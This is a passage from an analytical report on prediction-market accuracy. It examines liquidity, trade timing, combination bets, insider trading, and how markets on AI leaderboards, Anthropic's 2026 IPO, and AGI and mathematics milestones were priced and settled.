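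These contracts are unusually easy to forecast, because the sample includes only markets that spent at least a week near certainty. The discount matters even less in markets that stay near 50 cents.

The cost of waiting for a payout also can't explain Le's result for political contracts. At 4% a year, locking up a dollar for a week costs less than a tenth of a cent, but a price of 70 cents is 13 cents below what a probability of 83% implies. Le suggests that politics attracts traders with strong, opposing convictions, whose bets keep prices closer to 50 cents. The trading records can't confirm this because they don't contain the traders' beliefs.

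When an AI contract settles in two years, a forecaster can use interest rates to estimate the discount in a near-certain price and correct for it. The larger problem is that traders may not know what will happen, which this correction doesn't solve.

### Following the same contracts over time

The scores above compare different contracts at different horizons, so they partly reflect which questions people ask. Markets that run for half a year may be about harder subjects than markets that run for two weeks. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), an essay by Dan Schwarz, who runs an AI forecasting company, has the same problem. In a Hacker News discussion of the essay, Schwarz wrote that the right test is to take markets that run for at least 90 days and compare their accuracy 90 and 30 days before the end. Schwarz had run this test on other prediction market data and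 found the later forecasts more accurate, but had not run it on Kalshi or Polymarket data.

*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) sorts 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and hockey games in spring 2026 by how long before the end of the game they were made. Prices were almost perfectly calibrated between four hours and half an hour before the end. But in the last ten minutes, hockey contracts priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never paid out.

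Moshrefi suggests that people holding losing bets pay too much for the other side as insurance. A simpler explanation is that the study counts back from when the game actually ended, which traders didn't know in advance. If a losing hockey team ties the score in the last minute, the game goes to overtime, and the trades made just before the goal fall outside the last ten minutes. The trades that remain in that group come mostly from games in which the comeback failed. This would also explain why the distortion was largest in hockey and smallest in basketball, where a losing team can more easily win without overtime.

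The same problem can arise with AI contracts. Suppose a contract pays if a company releases a certain model before 2028, and the platform closes it as soon as that happens. If the release comes in June 2027, a researcher who counts back from the closing date will put the trades from May in the group with less than a month to go. But in May, traders thought the contract might stay open until December and resolve No. Only a Yes can close the contract early, so the short-horizon group will contain too many Yes outcomes. Grouping trades by the time left until the contract's deadline would avoid this error.

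### Does more liquidity make prices more accurate?

"Liquidity" can refer to several measures of a market. Trading volume is how much money has changed hands so far, and people often treat a market with millions of dollars of bets as more reliable than one with a few thousand. Order-book depth is how much people are offering to buy or sell now. The size of individual trades is separate from volume, since one person buying 10,000 contracts can produce the same volume as a thousand people buying ten each.

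Schwarz compared trading volume with accuracy in 5,703 resolved Kalshi and Polymarket markets on questions that seemed potentially useful, such as war, tariffs and bank failures. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with higher volume tended to be more accurate. Among shorter markets, Schwarz found no statistically significant relationship, either 30 or 7 days before the end. This may be because popular short-term markets attract people looking for entertainment, or because a few people account for much of the money.

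Schwarz counted dozens of markets on which company would have the top AI model on a given date, with about $25 million in total trading volume. If AI markets resemble the others, high volume is some evidence that a price is accurate several months before resolution, but little evidence that a weekly market's price is. Even for long markets, the relationship doesn't prove that volume causes accuracy, because popular subjects may also have better public information.

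Election markets provide some evidence that very low volume makes prices less accurate. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compared Kalshi's prices before the 2024 US elections with forecasts based on polls. Kalshi did better in the presidential race and in every battleground state. But in 24 races for the House of Representatives, where people traded less than $250,000 in all, its Brier score was 0.241, barely better than answering 50% every time, while the polling website FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192. Kalshi had opened those contracts only six days before the election, so traders also had little time to correct the prices.

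The presidential comparison is weak evidence that larger bets improve accuracy, because all the scores depend on the same result. Four markets without a low limit on bets had national Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185, while three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219. A forecaster who gave Trump a 59% chance every day would have scored about 0.17, but if Harris had won, that score would have been about 0.35, worse than the models.

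In a broader comparison, Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University studied about 2,500 markets with $2.5 billion in volume and found no accuracy advantage for the larger platforms, according to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*. Polymarket was the least accurate, followed by Kalshi, although Polymarket had by far the most money on the presidential election. However, each platform chooses its own contracts, so some may have had harder questions.

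Volume and accuracy may not go together because prices can adjust without any trades, as a researcher pointed out in the Hacker News discussion. If a company announces that it has delayed a model, people offering to buy the release contract at 60 cents can cancel their offers and post new ones at 30, which brings the price up to date.

**Order-book depth.** A market can have a narrow gap between the best bid and the best ask, a common measure of liquidity, and still be unable to absorb a large trade. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) measured the ten best price levels on each side of Polymarket's order books. In a typical market, the best level held only about 14% of the contracts across all ten, so someone placing a large order would have to accept several worse prices. In 9% of markets, the best level held more than half of the contracts.

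Wide gaps don't seem to indicate inaccurate prices either. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers 1.2 billion trades, found that markets with wider gaps had lower Brier scores. It attributes this to specialists, who set the prices in obscure markets that casual traders ignore. The scores may also be lower because many obscure contracts are about events that were never likely to happen, which are easy to forecast. Brier scores were higher in markets with trading patterns that usually indicate that some traders know more than others.

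In *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*, Tetlock (2008) examined short-term sports and finance contracts on the TradeSports exchange. The more liquid contracts were no better calibrated, and their prices were worse at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Tetlock attributes this to people who leave offers in the order book without considering that others may know more. Suppose people are offering to sell 5,000 contracts on a model release at 40 cents, and an employee learns that the release is now almost certain. The price stays at 40 cents until all 5,000 have been bought. If only 50 were on offer, a small purchase would be enough to move the price.

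**Trade size.** Larger political trades on Kalshi took place at less accurate prices. Le found a slope of 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. A 70-cent price therefore corresponded to a probability of about 81% in the large trades and 73% in the single-contract trades. The large trades could still involve little money, since 101 contracts at 50 cents cost about $50.

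Longer waiting times can't explain the difference, because the large trades were made a median of about 9 days before the close, compared with 36 days for single-contract trades. The result held when Le treated all contracts on the same event as one observation, although the size of the effect became very uncertain. On Polymarket, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. In the other five subjects on Kalshi, trade size made little difference.

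Trade size is not a reliable sign of experience, since a newcomer can place one big bet and an experienced trader can make thousands of small trades. Crane and Strumpf, who could follow individual accounts, found that people with more than 5,000 trades produced 79% of the volume in Kalshi's 2024 election markets and earned the highest returns. People who traded only once earned the lowest.

The price of a contract with hardly any trading deserves suspicion, especially if the contract has just opened. Once there is more trading, who is trading and what they know seem to matter more than the amount of money, so this evidence doesn't support a simple rule that more liquidity means more accuracy.

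### What combination markets have done in practice

Hanson and colleagues at George Mason University tested markets in linked forecasts in two projects, DAGGRE, which covered world politics, and its successor SciCast, which covered science and technology. Participants used points instead of money. They could forecast one event on the assumption that another would happen, which would have let them link the stages of an outcome, such as an announced proof and its verification.

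Sun and colleagues, from the same team, describe a program that such a market can use to keep track of these bets. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, funded their work. The program stores each trade as a table of gains and losses covering only the events in that trade. When an event resolves, the program deletes the outcomes that are no longer possible. For example, a bet on verification given an announcement becomes an ordinary bet on verification once the company announces a proof. The tests measured the program's speed, so they show that a platform can manage many linked bets but not that the links improve the forecasts.

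Kalshi has made joint contracts available on a much larger scale. A user can pick several events, and the exchange creates a contract on that combination if it doesn't already exist. Nechepurenko counted millions of combinations in one week of August 2026. They averaged nearly nine legs each, but mostly reused the same popular ones. The most popular leg appeared more than a million times, while the median leg appeared 19 times. Two legs picked at random from all the combinations would match about once in 720 tries, the same rate as if there were 720 equally popular legs, although there were actually 83,701 different legs. Millions of joint contracts therefore don't mean that traders are studying millions of different relationships.

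Kalshi's parlays also tend to be more overpriced the more legs they have. Moshrefi compared the price of each of 12,639 parlays with the product of its legs' prices. Each leg was on a different game, so the results should have been close to independent. The median price of parlays with two to four legs was almost exactly the product. It was 7% above the product for parlays with eight legs and 31% above for those with eleven, although few parlays had eleven legs.

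Moshrefi also found that parlays priced at 30 cents won only about 24% of the time. The markup explains only part of this shortfall, since removing even the 7% leaves a price of 28 cents. The sample covers just 15 days, and many parlays shared the same games, so a few unexpected results could explain much of the rest.

Dealers could add a markup to the correct value of a contract that pays only if every stage of an AI outcome succeeds. Because the stages are linked, that correct value isn't simply the product of their prices. Someone who reads the contract's price as a probability may then overestimate the chance that every stage succeeds when the chain of stages is long. Moshrefi's results suggest that the markup would be small for chains of four stages or fewer.

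Arbitrage should keep the prices of linked contracts consistent, but there has been little of it between separate markets. Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, searched a year of Polymarket trades, up to April 2025, for people who had bought or sold combinations that guaranteed a profit. They estimated the total profit at about $40 million:

| Where the prices were inconsistent | Estimated profit |
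|---|---|
| Yes and No on the same outcome | $10.6 million |
| Different outcomes in the same market | $29.0 million |
| Outcomes in two linked markets | $95,000 |

The total may include some ordinary bets, because Saguillo and colleagues counted purchases up to about an hour apart as one transaction. Someone who bought Yes and then bought No after its price fell would appear to have made a guaranteed profit, although the first purchase was a gamble.

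Researchers used an AI model to find linked markets by comparing the wording of contracts, then checked the likely matches themselves. Among more than 46,000 pairs of markets on the 2024 US election, they confirmed only 13 that were linked closely enough to guarantee a profit when their prices were inconsistent. One pair combined a market on who would win the popular vote with one on whether the popular vote winner would become president. Traders had made money from inconsistencies in a few of these pairs. Most of the opportunities arose when liquidity was low, and the average maximum profit was about $100.

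The small profit between markets could mean that prices were usually consistent, or that correcting them wasn't worth the effort. We can learn little from it about the stages of a longer process, because Saguillo and colleagues compared only markets on the same topic with the same end date. They left out looser links, such as a team winning a semifinal and then the final. Their search would also have missed a "before 2027" contract that cost more than the "before 2028" contract on the same event.

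## Markets on AI models and companies: cases and how they were settled

The evidence on AI contracts comes mainly from individual markets. In the best-known ones, traders bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a given month. Polymarket's monthly trading totals for these markets from August 2025 to October 2026 add up to about $202 million, based on the figures in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). Kalshi's add up to about $12 million, even though that figure counts each contract as $1, regardless of what the buyer paid.

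### Which company has the best model

Both platforms use the text leaderboard of Arena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena. Arena converts people's votes between anonymous answers into scores with a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model, which Lance! compares to the Elo ratings used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads another by *d* points should win a vote between them with probability

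1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

On November 24, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,539 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked second with 1,528. An 11-point lead means voters would choose Carbon's answer over Argon's about 51.6% of the time. Few users would notice that difference, but a contract on first place pays a full dollar or nothing.

The two platforms' rules for December 2026 differ in several ways:

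| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract names | a model | a company |
| Check on December 31 | 10 a.m. Eastern | noon Eastern |
| Column used | Rank (UB) | Rank |
| First tie-breaker | Arena score | Arena score, including unrounded digits |
| Later tie-breakers | more votes, then earlier release | alphabetical order of companies |

"UB" stands for "upper bound". This ranking allows for the margin of error in the scores, so several models can share first place and the tie-breakers can decide the winner.

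The leaderboard also has a setting called style control, which corrects for voters' preference for longer answers and heavier formatting. The main contracts on both platforms use the ranking with style control off, as DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* (2026) explains. But the site turns it on by default, according to the rules in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, which describes a separate contract for betting on the default ranking. Someone who opens the leaderboard to check a bet on one of the main contracts may therefore see a different ranking from the one used to settle it.

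Polymarket has changed its rules for deciding which company has the best AI model. In October 2025, the company with the highest Arena score won, and ties went to the company whose name came first alphabetically, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*. By June 2026, rank decided the winner and unrounded scores broke ties, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*.

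Whether a market names a model or a company has mattered more than the two hours between the checks. In July, September and October 2026, every model that Kalshi had listed lost, while Polymarket paid out on Anthropic twice and on Google once. In April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, and the company's price on Polymarket rose to 93.5%. Anthropic won, but the model in first place at the end of April, May and June was a version of the older Opus 4.6, so a bet on Opus 4.7 by name would have lost.

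### The chain behind the price

A company that isn't in the lead has to get through several stages to win. It must release a stronger model, Arena must list the model and collect enough votes, and the model must rank first when the leaderboard is checked.

In mid-August 2026, Kalshi had a deadline ladder on the release of Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro. Lance! reported prices of 1% for a release before August 16, 6% before August 21 and 27% before the end of the month. Google could win the August contract with that model only if the model came out in time, so the prices implied at most a 27% chance of winning this way. If Arena had an 80% chance of ranking the model by the check once it was released, and a ranked model had a 50% chance of being first, Google's chance of winning with it would have been about 11%.

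Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, Claude Mythos 5, was held up at the first stage. Approved organizations were already using it, but Kalshi traders put the chance of a public release before 2027 at only 17% because Anthropic restricted access over concerns about cybersecurity and biology. A low price on a release contract can therefore reflect a decision to hold a model back rather than doubt about whether the company can build it.

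First place on Arena is also only one definition of "best". In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On November 24, Polymarket traders still gave Google a 97% chance of winning that month's contract and Anthropic about 1%. These prices don't contradict the index, because Arena's votes don't measure the same thing as the index's tests.

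The date matters as much as the measure. Kalshi has another contract that pays if a company reaches first place at any time during 2026. In April, its prices implied a 62% chance for OpenAI and 55% for xAI. In Polymarket's contract for the end of March, the same companies had opened at 12% and 5.5%. A company has many chances to lead briefly over several months, but a month-end contract pays only if the company is leading when the ranking is checked.

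### Late changes and misleading volume

The company that won Polymarket's monthly market changed only twice in the 15 months covered by DeFi Rate's table, from Google to Anthropic in February 2026 and back to Google in October. Someone who bet each month on the previous month's winner would have been right 12 times out of 14. Traders couldn't have known in advance that changes would be so rare, and at the start of March they gave Anthropic, the February winner, only a 54% chance of winning again.

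The February change followed Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5. The model was first on Arena by the next day, more than three weeks before the check. In August 2025, OpenAI's price on Polymarket reached 73% in the middle of the month, but Google regained the lead and won. DeFi Rate's table records the winner at the end of each month, not each day's leader, so it can't show how often the lead changed in the last few days.

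Prices can also look wrong when the scores are close. PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* quotes a Kalshi user who, in August 2025, couldn't understand why the prices were so far apart in what looked like a tie. One possible reason is that a small lead can be fairly safe. If both models already have many votes and no release is due, the scores will barely move before the check, so a two-point lead is almost as safe as a 20-point lead.

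Trading volume is a poor guide to how close a race is. Raab (2025), in *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses*, reported that trading across AI markets had reached about $20 million in August 2025. In Polymarket's October 2025 market, Microsoft was the most traded company, with $1.1 million of the $4.7 million total, though it never came close to winning. Google, which won, accounted for only $417,000. Some of the Microsoft trading may have come from people buying near-certain No contracts for a small, safe return, which adds to the volume but provides little information about who will win.

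### Release dates and people who know them

A contract on a release date covers only the first stage, and some of the company's employees usually know the date before the public does. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to The Information.

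In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. The data company Unusual Whales found these bets in Polymarket's public ledger, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts on OpenAI events since March 2023, using signs such as the age of the account and the size of the bet. Two days after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, one new account bet that he would return. It made more than $16,000 and never bet again.

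These patterns suggest that the traders were insiders, but don't prove it. News of a coming launch also attracts newcomers, and the report doesn't give the number of new accounts that bet heavily on the wrong date. OpenAI's investigation is stronger evidence. In early 2026 the company told its staff that it had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, although it didn't publish the trades.

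US prosecutors have since brought a criminal case against a Google engineer who allegedly used internal data to bet on which people would top Google's 2025 search rankings. He risked about $2.7 million and made about $1.2 million, according to the complaints described in Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets* (2026). An outside observer noticed that the account had been right on 22 of 23 predictions, and the FBI then traced the cryptocurrency payments to the engineer, according to BGR's *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (2026). The fraud charges rest on the rule that someone who receives confidential information through a position of trust may not trade on it for personal gain.

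### Do insiders make prices better?

*Mantic Monday*, the forecasting column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that insider trading hurts other traders but helps people who only want accurate probabilities. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has similarly praised the financial incentive to reveal information, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Kalshi bans insider trading and has punished users for it.

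A simple model shows how the benefit and the harm arise together. Suppose a release has a 40% chance, and one trader in ten is an insider who knows the answer. The other nine are equally likely to buy or sell, whatever the truth. If the release is coming, the next order is a purchase with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If it isn't, the probability is 0.45. After a purchase, the chance of a release is therefore

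(0.4 × 0.55) / (0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.45) = 44.9%.

After a sale, it is 35.3%. Each order makes the price more accurate on average. But people who post offers will lose money to insiders unless they charge at least 45 cents for a contract and pay no more than 35. Without insiders, they could both buy and sell at 40. Ordinary traders pay for the insiders' profits through this ten-cent gap, and some will stop trading.

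This trade-off depends on when someone needs the forecast. In the browser case, the suspicious bets came less than two days before the launch, so they could have made the price more accurate only for that long. Someone planning six months ahead would gain nothing from them, and could be worse off if fear of insiders had already driven other traders away.

Insiders also know more about some stages than others. An OpenAI employee may know when a model will come out, but not how Arena's users will vote or what Google will release the following week. Insiders' trades should therefore improve the accuracy of release-date prices more than that of leaderboard prices. A few employees can also change the release date, and one with a large bet on a missed deadline would profit from a delay.

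### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In early March 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US government led to a chain of linked forecasts. The Pentagon had just declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given to an American firm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft are military contractors and supply much of Anthropic's computing power, so the ban could have destroyed the company.

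Traders had to consider whether the designation would survive in court and how much damage it would do if it survived. Astral Codex Ten reported that prediction markets put its chance of surviving at 28%. A contract on the trading site Ventuals tracked Anthropic's expected value at its initial public offering. That value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then returned to $550 billion within a day or two.

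These figures can be combined to estimate how much damage traders expected. Let *V* be the company's expected value if the designation survived, and assume that it would still be worth $550 billion if it didn't. At the low point,

0.28*V* + 0.72 × 550 = 475,

which gives a *V* of about $282 billion, a loss of almost half. Once the price had recovered, the same equation gives $550 billion, or no loss at all. Nothing in the law or the company's finances changed enough in two days to justify such a difference, so at least one of the two prices was probably a poor estimate.

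Astral Codex Ten gave reasons to expect little damage. Anthropic argued that the designation covered only work done under military contracts, and lawyers seemed to agree. Large investors such as Amazon and Google had reason to lobby for this narrow reading. Astral Codex Ten estimated that, under this reading, Anthropic might lose about 10% of its business. If the company's value also fell by 10%, a 28% chance of that loss would lower its expected value by only about $15 billion, which would be hard to see in a price that had just moved by $75 billion.

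The dispute also brought Anthropic publicity, and its Claude app rose to first place in the App Store. If this publicity raised what the company would be worth without the designation by 5%, the recovered price of $550 billion would be consistent with a value of $479 billion if the designation survived. The price alone therefore can't show whether the designation was harmless or whether good publicity offset its harm. A conditional contract on the company's value, refunded if the courts struck the designation down, would have measured the first stage's effect on the second more directly.

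A Polymarket contract on Anthropic reaching a valuation of $500 billion during 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. The column treats this as the same story, but this contract regained only half of its loss. Traders were right that the company would pass the threshold. Private investors valued it at $965 billion in May, according to Polymarket's notes on a later contract.

### Forecasting the IPO

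Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The offer price was $83, the first trade was at $111.50 and the closing price was $97.17, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Earlier markets had forecast different parts of this outcome:

| When | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March | Value of about $550 billion at the IPO | About $1.3 trillion at the first close |
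| June | 60% (Kalshi): IPO confirmed by September 30 | No |
| June | 21% (Polymarket): shares trading by September 30 | No |
| June | 74% (Polymarket): shares trading by December 31 | Yes |
| August | 90% (Kalshi): Anthropic lists before OpenAI | Yes |
| Early November | 66% (Polymarket): value of $1.50–1.75 trillion | About $1.3 trillion |
| November 19, before trading | 51% (Polymarket): value of $1.25–1.50 trillion | About $1.3 trillion |
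| November 19, before trading | 15% (Polymarket): first trade at $110–120 | $111.50 |
| November 19, before trading | 22% (Polymarket): close at $90–100 | $97.17 |

The March forecast was right that Anthropic would survive, but its estimate of the company's value was less than half the actual figure. Anthropic's revenue grew enormously between March and November, and its value depended far more on that growth than on one court case, so the error doesn't show that traders misjudged the designation.

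The June prices come from *Prediction-Market Pricing of the 2026 Mega-IPOs* (Armani, 2026). The two September prices show how a small difference in wording can hide a large disagreement. Kalshi's contract paid once the IPO was confirmed, for example when the company set a price for the shares. Polymarket's paid only when the shares began trading, normally one or two business days later. Dividing Polymarket's price by Kalshi's gives a 35% chance that shares would be trading by September 30 if the IPO was confirmed by then. That is far too low for two events so close together, unless traders expected confirmation at the very end of the month.

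Armani attributes the gap to uncertainty about whether the listing would come before the deadline. A simpler explanation is that the two groups of traders disagreed. Buying No on Kalshi for about 40 cents and Yes on Polymarket for about 21 would have paid a dollar unless confirmation came by September 30 but trading didn't start by then. But the platforms have separate users, and total trading on both sets of contracts was only about $470,000, so a large price difference could persist. CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* reported that Anthropic didn't publish its filing until late October, so Polymarket's lower figure was the better forecast for the September deadline. For the December deadline, Kalshi's 89% was better than Polymarket's 74%.

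Markets on which of the two companies would go public first changed even more. In May, Kalshi traders gave OpenAI an 84% chance of listing first. By mid-August, after Anthropic had moved forward with its IPO paperwork, they gave Anthropic a 90% chance. The later forecast was right, but much of the uncertainty was gone by then.

### One closing price and several valuations

Settling the valuation contracts also required a share count, because the closing price of $97.17 gives different values for the company depending on which shares are included. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion counting only existing shares, and about $1.8 trillion on a "fully diluted" basis, which includes shares that employees and others could still receive. The Business Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* put the value at roughly $1.75 trillion. The same closing price could therefore put the company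 in different ranges of the Polymarket contract.

The rules reproduced by Polymarket Explorer settle the question by multiplying the closing price by the number of shares outstanding. The result falls between $1.25 trillion and $1.50 trillion. In early November, traders gave that range only a 6.5% chance and favored the next range up.

Professional investors had lowered their estimates by then. In early October, prospective buyers thought a fair value might be as high as $2 trillion. After a company briefing and a fall in technology shares on November 5, they were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. If they were using the same share count as the contract, their estimates were much closer to the result than Polymarket's price. The contract had only about $319,000 in trading volume, and confusion over the share count may also have affected its price.

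By the morning of the IPO, traders had moved to the correct range, giving it a 51% chance. *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German stock-market site, lists their other forecasts that day. They gave a first trade above $120 only a 3% chance but a close above $120 a 19% chance, so they thought the shares could rise during the day. Instead the shares opened high and fell. Before trading began, a separate Polymarket contract tracking the share price was at $104.08, about 7% below the first trade. In June, the equivalent contract on SpaceX had been too high, and the first trade in the actual shares was 13% below it. Two errors in opposite directions are too few to show a bias, but they give an idea of how far off such a price can be just hours before trading begins.

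### Who decides what happened

On Kalshi, a staff member decides whether an event meets the contract's rules. On Polymarket, as described earlier, a second challenge sends the question to a vote by holders of the UMA token. Voters submit hidden votes and then reveal them, which typically takes about two days, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote*. Holders with more tokens have more votes, and voters on the losing side forfeit some tokens to the winners.

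UMA's voting resembles a self-resolving market, since nobody checks the voters' answer against the truth. Hochgürtel (2026), in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, argues that it rewards voters for predicting what the majority will decide, whereas an arbitrator is supposed to judge independently. Astral Codex Ten is more favorable, arguing that the true answer is the easiest one for strangers to agree on and that UMA tokens would lose value if people stopped trusting the votes. This defense is weakest when a question's wording is ambiguous, because then no single answer is obvious.

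Voters may also have money on the result. Suppose a voter expects to lose $500 in tokens for voting with the minority, but holds Yes contracts that will pay $20,000 if Yes wins. Voting Yes is profitable if it raises the chance of a Yes result by more than 2.5 percentage points, which only a voter with many tokens could do. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal found some voters held positions in the markets they were deciding. The same investigation, as cited by The Defiant, found that the ten largest accounts cast more than half of the votes in most disputed markets.

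Disputes are rare, however. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructs the history of 185,550 Polymarket questions up to the end of November 2025. Traders challenged 1,604 of the first proposed answers, or about 1%. The rate was 2.6% in one older version of the system and 0.3% in the newest, which can restrict who proposes answers. The newest version also handled different questions, so the restriction may not have caused the difference.

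Most questions moved quickly once somebody had proposed an answer. If nobody objected, the result was recorded a median of one to ten minutes after the challenge period ended, depending on the version. After a first challenge, a new proposal typically arrived within an hour. After a second challenge, the median time to a recorded result was about three to four days. These figures don't cover the full wait after an event, because Nechepurenko couldn't observe when the evidence became public. They also exclude the time between the recorded result and winners collecting their money.

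Disputes are few but can involve a lot of money. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) put trading in disputed Polymarket events at $972 million. In one $16 million market, on whether the US government would declassify UFO files in 2025, the voters settled on Yes although the government had released no documents, according to CryptoSlate.

Rules can also change while people hold contracts. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by question creators, most of them made after the question had entered the system but before anyone proposed an answer. For example, if a contract depends on whether a company will "release" a model, the creator might clarify whether access for selected customers counts. That could move the price sharply even if the company's plans hadn't changed.

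Traders on Polymarket bet more than $6 million that "AI" would be Time magazine's Person of the Year for 2025, but the magazine chose "the Architects of AI". 404 Media reported that Polymarket and Kalshi both decided that the people who build AI are not AI, so bets on "AI" lost. Some traders were furious because they had correctly predicted the subject of the cover. To price the contract correctly, they also needed to predict whether the magazine would honor the technology or its makers.

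## Forecasts of AI capability milestones: markets, platforms and expert panels

The Time contract depended on what "AI" meant. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) also depend on a definition, because there is no leaderboard or official announcement to settle whether it has arrived. Question writers have to choose a test for it, and their choice can move the forecast by years.

### Defining AGI

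Metaculus' main AGI question requires a single system to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who can send text, images and audio try to tell it from a person
- control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from the instructions
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects
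- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, on the first try

The question therefore works like a joint contract. Suppose each test has an 80% chance of being passed by the end of 2030. If the tests are independent, the chance that all four are passed by then is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If a single advance would deliver all of them, the chance is 80%. Either way, the forecast date for passing all four can't be earlier than the date for the hardest test. In early 2025, when Metaculus' median was around the middle of 2030, the hardest test appeared to be the robot test, so the median was largely a forecast about robotics rather than about when AI could do office work.

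The wording adds two less obvious steps. A single system must pass every test, although different companies might build the best robot controller and the best coding system. Somebody must also run the tests. By early 2025, most of the best models had no published results on MMLU or APPS, so a system could meet the definition long before anyone showed that it did.

A popular set of Manifold questions defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, without requiring a robot or a named exam. In early 2025, traders put the probability of AGI at 14% before 2026, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029. This implies a median of spring 2028, about two years earlier than Metaculus' date. The different definitions probably explain part of the gap, but the two sites also have different users.

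A third version of the question was whether OpenAI would announce during 2025 that it had created AGI. Polymarket traders put the probability at 27% and Kalshi traders at 24%, well above Manifold's 14% for AGI arriving that year. Either traders thought OpenAI might announce AGI before achieving it, or the groups disagreed. OpenAI made no such announcement.

By December 24, 2025, Metaculus' estimate had moved later, to May 2033, according to a Manifold question about the year ahead. Forecasters had added almost three years to the date during a year of rapid AI progress. The Manifold question also offered a bet on whether the estimate would move earlier than 2030 at any time in 2026. This bet resolves within about a year, but like the chains of yearly markets described earlier, it rewards people for predicting other forecasters' estimates.

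### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, gave forecasters a much clearer milestone. In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an AI less than an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. They agreed that Yudkowsky would earn "one bit" of credit if he was right, because 16% is twice 8% and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1.

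In July 2024 a Google DeepMind system reached silver standard, but it took far longer on some problems than the contest allows. A market on the question then stood at 69%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold standard in July 2025, and several AI systems achieved perfect scores in 2026.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, had asked the same question. Its superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold by 2025, and its subject experts gave 8.6%. The tournament also asked about three other AI tests. Across all four, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups expected slower progress, especially the superforecasters. However, the four results depended on the same general improvement in language models, so they provide much less evidence than four unrelated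 results would.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Forecasters made a larger error about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof developed with the company's AI model Claude.

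A year earlier, Metaculus' median date for a solution was December 2059. That forecast came from only 21 people and appears beside a question by Metaculus user isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Metaculus' projection was in the 2040s in July 2026 and was 2035 just before the announcement.

Forecasters had several warnings between July and November. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had improved a known result about the Riemann function but had not resolved the hypothesis. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to another Millennium problem, and on October 6 it announced a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) describes as a stepping stone to the full version. The projected date moved about a decade closer over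 these months but was still nine years too late.

Mowshowitz calls it slightly unfair to treat the 2035 figure as a current prediction, because many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date. As a result, a published median can lag for months and then jump. Suppose 30 people last forecast in July and said 2045, while 20 forecast in November and said 2030. A simple median would be 2045. If the site gave each November forecast twice the weight, the newer group would outweigh the older by 40 to 30, and the median would drop to 2030.

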